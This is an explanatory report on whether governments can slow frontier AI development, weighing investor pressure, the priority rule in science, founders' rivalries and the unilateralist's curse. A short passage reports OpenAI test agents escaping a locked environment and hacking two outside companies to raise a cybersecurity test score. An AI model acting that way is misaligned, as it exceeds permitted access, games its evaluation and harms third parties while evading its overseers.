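# Can governments slow frontier AI? Political will against commercial, research and geopolitical pressure

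## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. In 2026 the heads of most of the leading frontier AI companies publicly said that this work should slow down, but their companies continued it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. By then the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House.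 On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) noted that there was still no new law and that the models were growing more powerful.

Observers disagree about why a company would build something it wants slowed. Anthropic's own answer, in a passage that Lawfare quoted, is that it has made a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety had better be among those in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the worry may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants slowed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is blunter and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Nor do all the industry's leaders want a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against the idea in July, Semafor reported, on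 the ground that a few institutions should not have superintelligence to themselves. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.)

Whatever the companies' motives, they have not set themselves a limit as strict as the one they ask for. Whether governments can set it depends on political will (roughly, the readiness of enough decision-makers to act), their legal tools, and what rival countries do in the meantime.

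### Who builds frontier AI, and why its speed became a political matter

Few organisations work at the frontier, largely because training and running the models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. In the United States the main ones are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI. Younger laboratories such as Thinking Machines are trying to join them; SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists it among the companies building frontier models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Chinese developers are closing the gap through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

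The frontier also moves quickly, so a rule written for today's best models soon covers ordinary ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding about half the time. Two years later, its best model could do the same with tasks that take a person 12 hours.

This speed became a political question because AI was playing a growing part in AI research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, so that progress speeds itself up. In the full form, an AI system would design and train its successor with no human help. That has not happened, but AI already does some of the work. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February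 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this overstates the true gain because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Code is only part of research, and Anthropic's results on other tests are more uneven. The company asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system, without breaking it. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic also tested how well its models choose what to work on. It took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked the models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments,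 where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People therefore still set the direction of research, but models can do a growing share of the work that follows without them.

OpenAI has also said that its GPT-5.3-Codex model helped build itself, and Google DeepMind has said that one of its models made its own training more efficient, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028.

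Experts disagree about how far the loop can accelerate. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slow steps in a process limit the speed of the whole. If people do a tenth of the work in building a model and AI does the rest instantly, the work goes ten times faster, but improving the AI can't speed it up further unless AI takes over some of the remaining tenth. Anthropic has already met this problem, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude produces it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 workshop where experts split between those who expected rapid progress towards full automation and those who expected an early plateau. The two groups start from different assumptions about how research works, so new data may not settle the argument. Events since then have favoured the first group. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had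 been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation.

The workshop's participants agreed more readily on why automation makes oversight harder. When AI does more of the research, people understand less of what went into a model. Faster progress also leaves researchers, executives and legislators less time to notice a problem and respond. Both effects are worse for outsiders because companies often use a new model for their own research before releasing it, so legislators may be debating outdated capabilities. Toner and colleagues expect even developers who dislike these effects to automate as fast as they can, because their competitors will.

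### Ways of going slower

Restraint here means deciding not to develop or deploy a technology, or to do so later or more slowly, despite a reason to go ahead. Public debate often confuses its different forms. For example, when Anthropic said in June that the world should have the *option* of a pause, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging one.

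Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, without stopping development. The word came into wider use through a July 2026 letter in which employees asked for the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*. For example, a pacing rule could require a company to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Training would continue, with gaps for testing.

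A pause is a temporary halt to developing more capable models, whether worldwide or at one company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Semafor reported more narrowly that the company stopped training the model involved.

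A ban either has no end date or lasts until a condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders wants both a pause and a law that makes the most advanced AI illegal. Public calls for a halt go back to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety soon counted more than 50,000 signatures on the statement.

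Refusing to deploy a model is the mildest of these measures for a developer. The company still builds the model but keeps it from the public, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, which it considered too powerful for general release, according to Tom's Hardware. This can keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, but it does little to slow the frontier, because the model can still speed up work inside the company. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about an early version of Mythos, and their median estimate was that it let them produce about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

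A company or country can take any of these measures alone or together with others. In a unilateral slowdown, one company or country slows down without any promise that its rivals will. Anthropic has done this to a small extent. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared that wait with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. The company's own wait is about a fifth as long as the one it would accept under a common rule. One reason, according to Anthropic's June report, is that a pause by a single laboratory could begin at once but would mainly change who is in front.

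### What pushes developers to go fast

Three drives inside a country push against a slowdown: profit, research credit and personal ambition. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion in June, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Scientists get credit mostly for reaching a result first, so one who waits may get none. Personal ambition includes a founder's belief that the technology will turn out better in his or her own hands. A fourth drive, rivalry between states, comes from outside the country. Governments want the military and economic strength they expect from AI, and fear that another government will have it first.

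These drives would do less harm if the people who acted on them also bore the consequences, but often they do not. An externality is a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. If a factory empties its waste into a river, the owner saves the price of disposal and the towns downstream pay to clean the water, so he pollutes more than he would if he paid both bills. The July break-in was a small example in AI. OpenAI stood to gain from testing a stronger model, and the companies that its agents hacked had no part in the test. That break-in did little damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth, most of it to people who had never dealt with the developer. Externalities can also be benefits. If AI leads to a cure, patients gain far more than the developer can charge, and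 a delay would hurt them. The case for slowing down therefore depends on weighing the extra harm from moving faster against what people lose by waiting.

Competition adds a separate problem, which would remain even if developers bore all the harm they caused. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice, when both make it, leaves both worse off than if they had both chosen otherwise. In this example, two developers, A and B, can each go slow or fast. The numbers below are invented. They represent everything a developer cares about, including its own safety, and higher is better.

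| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A goes fast | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast, because it takes the lead. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by going fast, because it at least keeps up. Going fast is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both went slow. People in the industry call the loss an actor expects if it slows down and its rivals do not "competitive pressure". Here, that loss is A's drop from 2 to 1.

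A promise between the two developers does not help, since each still gains by breaking it, but a penalty can change what each gains. If a government imposes a fine worth 2 points on any developer that goes fast, going fast yields 2 points against a slow rival and 0 against a fast one. Going slow still yields 3 and 1, so both slow down, and each ends up better off than without the fine. This is the simplest argument for a company to ask for a law that binds it.

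Real developers may not have these payoffs. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In the table, A would instead race ahead when B goes slow, because that earns it 4. If racing ahead alone were dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5, A would do best by going slow when B goes slow and fast when B goes fast. The two developers would then lack only assurance about each other, and good verification, meaning a way to check that each is doing what it promised, could be enough without any fine. But Anthropic's report also contains evidence for the harsher payoffs in the table. It describes the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because whoever carries on while the others pause could inherit the lead.

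Countries can stand in for the developers in the table, but no authority above them can impose the fine. Each government also has to regulate its own companies while relying on them to compete with other countries. The United States was doing both in mid-2026. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. In the same period, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The Trump administration publicly opposed heavy regulation for fear of losing ground to China, but its officials admitted in private that they could not leave the companies entirely alone. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by mid-July, fears about cyberattacks had twice led officials to improvise regulation, first of Anthropic's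 models and then of OpenAI's.

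## How money pushes companies to go faster

Frontier developers spend most of their money long before they earn it back. A company raises capital from investors who expect fast growth, then uses it to buy or rent chips and data centres. Chips lose value quickly because newer ones soon do the same work for less, and rent is due whether or not the company has a good model to sell. Customers want the best model they can get, and many can switch to a rival's. The company therefore recovers its money only by releasing better models before its rivals do. If it succeeds, it can raise and spend more on the next model.

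### From investors' money to the next model

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its finances before its initial public offering (IPO). Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, nearly twelve times that of 2024, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (2026). Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). When its shares began trading on 19 November, buyers briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, as Constantin noted in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). That valuation is about 30 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it makes sense only if revenue keeps multiplying.

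The spending rests on the same expectation. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that by early November Anthropic had promised to pay about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That was up from $518 billion in the draft prospectus that leaked in September, and equals 13 years of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so a short delay would not bankrupt it. A long stall in growth could, because the payments would still be due.

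Anthropic also pays extra to avoid waiting for compute. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. That spending and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

Models lose value too. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price cuts that came with new versions, along with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off growth between the two quarters. Many of the company's largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz links the slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. His close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files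 Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), concludes that the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors are thus paying for the process that most worries advocates of a slowdown. In November the company added that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, which would trigger extra safety rules.

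Many people who have never bought a share in an AI company also have savings that depend on this growth. In July 2026, Axios attributed roughly 40% of the stock market's value to expectations about AI and reported that a record third of Americans' wealth was in the same shares.

### When a company goes ahead

A company that looks only to its own returns will go ahead when its private gain exceeds the share of the expected harm that it will itself bear. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage the accident would do. In symbols, the company goes ahead if

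G > s × p × D

where G is its gain from acting now instead of waiting, p is the extra probability of an accident, D is the damage, and s is the share of the damage that falls on the company.

Suppose a company can release a model today or test it for six more weeks. In this invented example, releasing today earns the company an extra $3 billion but adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. The extra expected harm is $5 billion. If the company would bear a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $0.5 billion, and it releases the model. Society as a whole is worse off in expectation, unless users gain more than $2 billion from having the model early. The company would wait only if it expected to bear more than 60% of the damage. Liability law is one way to raise that share.

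Under this rule, rushing is sometimes the right choice. If the accident would do only $100 billion of damage, releasing today adds $1 billion of expected harm, and society as a whole is still better off.

A company cannot lose more than everything it has, so it is likely to bear the smallest share of the damage in the worst accidents. A company worth $2 trillion has more to lose than a start-up, and so more reason to be careful, but Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told them that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). The victims or the state would bear any damage beyond what the company and its insurers could pay.

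The rule doesn't account for the harm executives would themselves suffer in a catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Even so, one person's life or one company's value would be a tiny part of the total loss.

Securities law requires companies to describe these dangers to potential investors, but requires no equivalent document for the people an accident might hurt. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

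### What a six-week delay costs

The $3 billion gain in the example is roughly what six weeks can be worth to a company growing as fast as Anthropic, which sold about $1.3 billion a week on average in the third quarter and grew by about 3% a week. If a company with similar figures depends on a new model for this growth, and the model comes six weeks late, its sales stay flat for six weeks and then grow at the old rate.

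| | Model on time | Model six weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly sales after 6 weeks | $1.55 billion | $1.30 billion |
| Weekly sales after 13 weeks | $1.91 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Total sales over 13 weeks | $20.9 billion | $18.1 billion |

The six-week delay costs the company almost $3 billion in the first quarter. The company doesn't catch up afterwards, because in every later week it sells only what it would have sold six weeks earlier. If growth held at 3% a week for a full year, the company would lose about $26 billion of the $163 billion it would otherwise have sold.

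These figures are probably too high in assuming that growth would stop entirely, since older models would keep attracting customers for a while. The company would also spend less on serving customers, though it would save less if it had already rented its compute. But the figures are also too low because they don't count customers who leave. If a rival released its model on time and took a tenth of the late company's sales, the late company would lose another $1.8 billion in the first quarter. A rule that made both companies wait would prevent the loss to the rival, but not all of the loss from the delay itself.

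Companies can choose to accept a delay of about this length, as Anthropic has in training its next model. But the calculation explains why managers treat weeks as valuable, and OpenAI seems to have done so shortly before its worst security failure. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report of 29 September reprinted by Business Standard, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the July break-in. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures.

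The Chinese news site DoNews quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's response in 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers find. He also acknowledged that its safety work needed to improve faster, and said that the company had slowed some AI development.

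The New York Times relied on unnamed employees and on emails its reporters had seen, and closer monitoring might not have stopped the break-in. But David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases, has since made a similar complaint publicly. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without enough care, as 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026) recounts.

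### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, more than any company before it (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The money could in principle make it easier for the company to wait, but the listing also gave more people an interest in the share price. Employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day (Dina, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, 2026). Index funds may soon buy the stock, which would put it in the retirement accounts of people who never chose to invest in AI (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026).

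The new shareholders cannot vote the founders out, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and make its share offers less attractive to recruits. Mowshowitz also points out that the company did not promise investors that it would pace its development alone. Apart from admitting outside evaluators, it treats pacing as something the whole industry has to do.

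On 11 September, Altman ruled out an OpenAI IPO in 2026, telling Fortune that with "everything happening with safety" this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Market conditions were another reason to wait. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a main consideration was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then fallen sharply. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, adds that markets were still unsettled in September.

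OpenAI still depended on investors after the delay. Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private backers, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A private company avoids quarterly results and a daily share price, but it still has to grow into its valuation.

### Can competition reward caution?

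All this suggests a race to the bottom, in which each company drops a precaution because its rivals have dropped it. Amodei accepts that this danger is real, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he argues that competition can also produce a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable, the practice helps it attract people, and its rivals copy it to keep up.

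His main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the press.

This is one executive's account of his own company, but at least one public episode fits it. On 12 September, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. Less than three weeks later, six companies signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluators. Pressure from President Trump could explain equally well why they signed.

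Even if the mechanism leads companies to let evaluators in, it may not lead them to slow down. A company gives up some privacy and staff time when it admits evaluators, but it loses sales when it slows down. Anthropic's weaker third quarter suggests that customers notice which model is best. Recruits may care more about caution than customers do, but their patience is also limited. In September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of developing AI irresponsibly.

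A further objection is that a safety-minded company in the lead makes its rivals go faster. When it releases a better model, they have to respond, and investors see a reason to fund them. Amodei acknowledges this, writing that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Whether he is right depends on how much safer Anthropic has made other companies by example, and how much sooner dangerous models will arrive because of Anthropic. Both are hard to measure, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the answer.

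### What corporate form has constrained

Both companies have unusual legal structures meant to keep profit from being the only basis for decisions. So far, there is better evidence that these structures allow leaders to give up money than that they can force leaders to do so.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This gives directors legal protection if they turn down a profit, but outsiders have little power to enforce the balance because only shareholders can sue under Delaware law. Anthropic therefore added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. But according to Mowshowitz, the founders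 and employees can together overrule the trust, and both groups hold valuable shares.

Anthropic has made at least one expensive choice on principle. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. But the dispute was about how customers use the models, not how fast Anthropic builds them. The founders, who control most of the votes, might have made the same choice in an ordinary corporation.

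A nonprofit oversees OpenAI's business. Altman defended this "incredibly complicated structure" in September, saying the company must be able to make choices "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". The decisions to stop a training run after the July break-in and to slow some later work may be examples of such choices. But OpenAI had the same structure when executives put the release schedule ahead of employees' warnings.

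OpenAI's nonprofit board has openly used its power against the company's leadership once. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom held stakes in the business, threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

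## How research credit and personal ambition push in the same direction

A researcher who owns no shares in an AI company can still lose recognition by waiting, because most citations, jobs and prizes go to whoever publishes a result first. The sociologist Robert Merton analysed this custom, now known as the priority rule, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), where he asked why scientists have fought so bitterly over who was first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that vanity was not enough of an explanation, because modest people joined these fights, and so did friends who had nothing to gain. In his view, scientists who publish a discovery let anyone use it and keep only the credit for finding it, and whoever finds it second has little new to contribute.

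The rule leads scientists to share their findings quickly instead of hoarding them, but it also discourages caution. Suppose a paper would earn a researcher 100 points of credit if she published it today. Another month of work would raise that to 110, but there is a 20% chance that a rival would publish first and leave her with 20. Waiting would then earn her 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 20 = 92 points on average, so she publishes today. She would wait only if the risk were below about 11%. If she spent the month on a safety check that earned her no extra credit, any risk of being beaten to publication would lower her expected credit.

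In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found this kind of hurry in structural biology. Teams work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competitors, and teams finished those structures faster but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

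### The race over Navier–Stokes

A dispute in September 2026 brought the priority rule into frontier AI. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The problem carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with him privately, had used several companies' AI models to prove blowup for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. A computer check confirmed the proof on 22 August, and the two then began rewriting it so that people could read it.

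On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set that includes Navier–Stokes. The same day, it set an unreleased model to work on all the problems still open, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Two days later Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at the company that he and Alpöge had decided not to rush. The mathematician replied that details would be useful "to avoid competing here". About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, after 88 hours. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

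OpenAI told the pair the next day, and they soon released their own papers. Buckmaster apologised for their quality, calling the Euler paper "AI slop", and blamed outside pressure. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) also wrote that the pair had been forced to publish "far earlier than planned".

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Bubeck denies trying to take away Alpöge's credit for his own work, but has apologised for the remark about careers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* points out that no independent process has tested either account. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding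 tool. OpenAI says that nobody looked at their work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI said it would not claim the prize money, and both sides agree that it offered to let the pair publish first, so wanting the prize does not fully explain what it did. The purpose stated in its announcement was to tell the world how fast AI is progressing, which is also good advertising. Still, a rumour about a rival was enough to start an enormous effort within a day, and that effort led the pair to abandon their decision to take their time.

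In this case the hurry did little damage, because a computer had already checked that the proofs were correct. The European Mathematical Society, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), celebrated OpenAI's result but stressed that it followed a strategy close to one that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. By November there were more such proofs. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that a new Navier–Stokes proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster still needed a professional write-up, and that Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only as computer code. An AI developer that hurries has no equivalent of the proof checker for testing whether a new model is safe.

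### Curiosity and "technically sweet" work

Altman gave curiosity as another reason for the effort. He wrote that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved one of the problems, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". Curiosity can drive people even when no credit is at stake. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, gave the best-known description of this in April 1954, at a government hearing on whether he could be trusted with secrets. He said that when "you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do ...", and you argue about what to do with it only once it works. In the next sentence, quoted on the quotation site WIST (2025), he said it had been that way with the atomic bomb.

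Oppenheimer's full testimony complicates the common use of the remark to suggest that scientists can never resist an interesting problem. In 1949 he and his fellow government advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, although they thought it would probably succeed. He explained that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). But he also said he could only speculate about whether they would have taken the same view if they had known what they learned later. In another passage, which Quotewise reproduces, he called the 1949 design "a tortured thing" and the 1951 programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

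Oppenheimer had a reason to put it this way, since his critics accused him of obstructing the hydrogen bomb and he wanted to show that he had dropped his objections. But if his account is accurate, the moral objection relied on the technical doubts and weakened once they were resolved. Scientists may therefore find it easier to agree on restraint before anyone knows how to do the work.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose neural network research helped make modern AI possible, used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's line when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The New York Times reported that he had stopped doing so by May 2023, when he left Google and began to warn about AI in public.

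### Founders who did not trust each other

Founders have more power than most researchers to act on their personal beliefs, and a lawsuit has made some of their private reasoning public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. Emails disclosed in the case show that in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman told Musk it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won.

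By September 2017 OpenAI's founders had begun to worry that one of them could gain too much power through AI. They were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted control of it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman that the plan could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Sutskever pointed out that Musk worried Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could become a dictator through AI, so it made no sense to create a company that would let Musk become one. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered to him so much. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

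The trial didn't settle what any of this proves. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors never reached the question of whether the founders had broken their promises. Musk had asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and return up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026).

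Musk and OpenAI each questioned the other's motives. Musk said that Altman "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyers accused Musk of "sour grapes", according to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*. The lawyers also called the lawsuit a tactic to slow a competitor, which Musk denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) said the trial had exposed the "outsize ambitions" of a few billionaires. That may be a fair reading, but no court made such a finding.

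In the emails, the founders gave distrust of a particular rival as a reason to build, but we can't tell from the emails whether it was the main reason. Altman was writing to a rich man whose help he wanted, and people who want to lead a major project easily find reasons why others shouldn't.

The founders describe their motives as protective. Musk has long said that he helped to start OpenAI because Larry Page, a founder of Google, was not worried enough about AI. Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, writes that he began as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and moved to AI because he thought it would find them sooner. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster depends on who builds the technology and how, so a careful company can reduce it. He adds that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that Anthropic would stop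 if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

This "better us than them" argument makes fear a reason to build. Suppose a founder believes that the chance of disaster is 10% if a rival builds powerful AI first and 5% if his own company does. If he enters the race with an even chance of winning, the risk falls from 10% to 7.5%. The more dangerous he thinks the rival is, the more he gains by entering. But his entry may also make both companies hurry. If that raises the two risks to 12% and 8%, the average is back at 10%, and he has sped up the race without reducing the risk.

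The argument therefore works only if the rival would have gone ahead anyway, the newcomer is safer, and the newcomer doesn't speed up the race too much. Founders are poor judges of whether their own company is safer. If the heads of four companies each believe theirs is the safest, at least three are wrong. Distrust of Google helped produce OpenAI, and disagreements inside OpenAI helped produce Anthropic and xAI, so people who were worried about the field added three strong competitors to it.

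### Why one willing actor is enough

Even if every founder meant well, a large group of them would probably include one who misjudged the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several people who could each do something that would affect everyone, such as publishing the genome of a deadly virus. All of them want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether acting would do more good than harm, and estimates contain errors. Even if most of them see that acting would be harmful, the one who most overestimates the benefits goes ahead.

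If each of n people has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 41% for five people and 65% for ten. To keep that chance at 10% for ten people, each could be wrong only about 1% of the time.

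Independence is a strong assumption, because AI developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and watch each other's mistakes, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always made the same decision, the chance that someone wrongly went ahead would be only 10%. If they decided alike half the time and independently the other half, it would be about 38%. A developer that sees nine capable rivals holding back also has a reason to ask what they know.

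Several other factors make the problem worse in practice. In the formula, everyone has the same p, but a single reckless actor with a p of 50% raises the group's risk to at least 50%, however careful the others are. People who found AI companies are also likely to be more optimistic about AI than the average expert. And where being first brings a reward, other people's restraint can tempt someone to go ahead, because the reward is still available.

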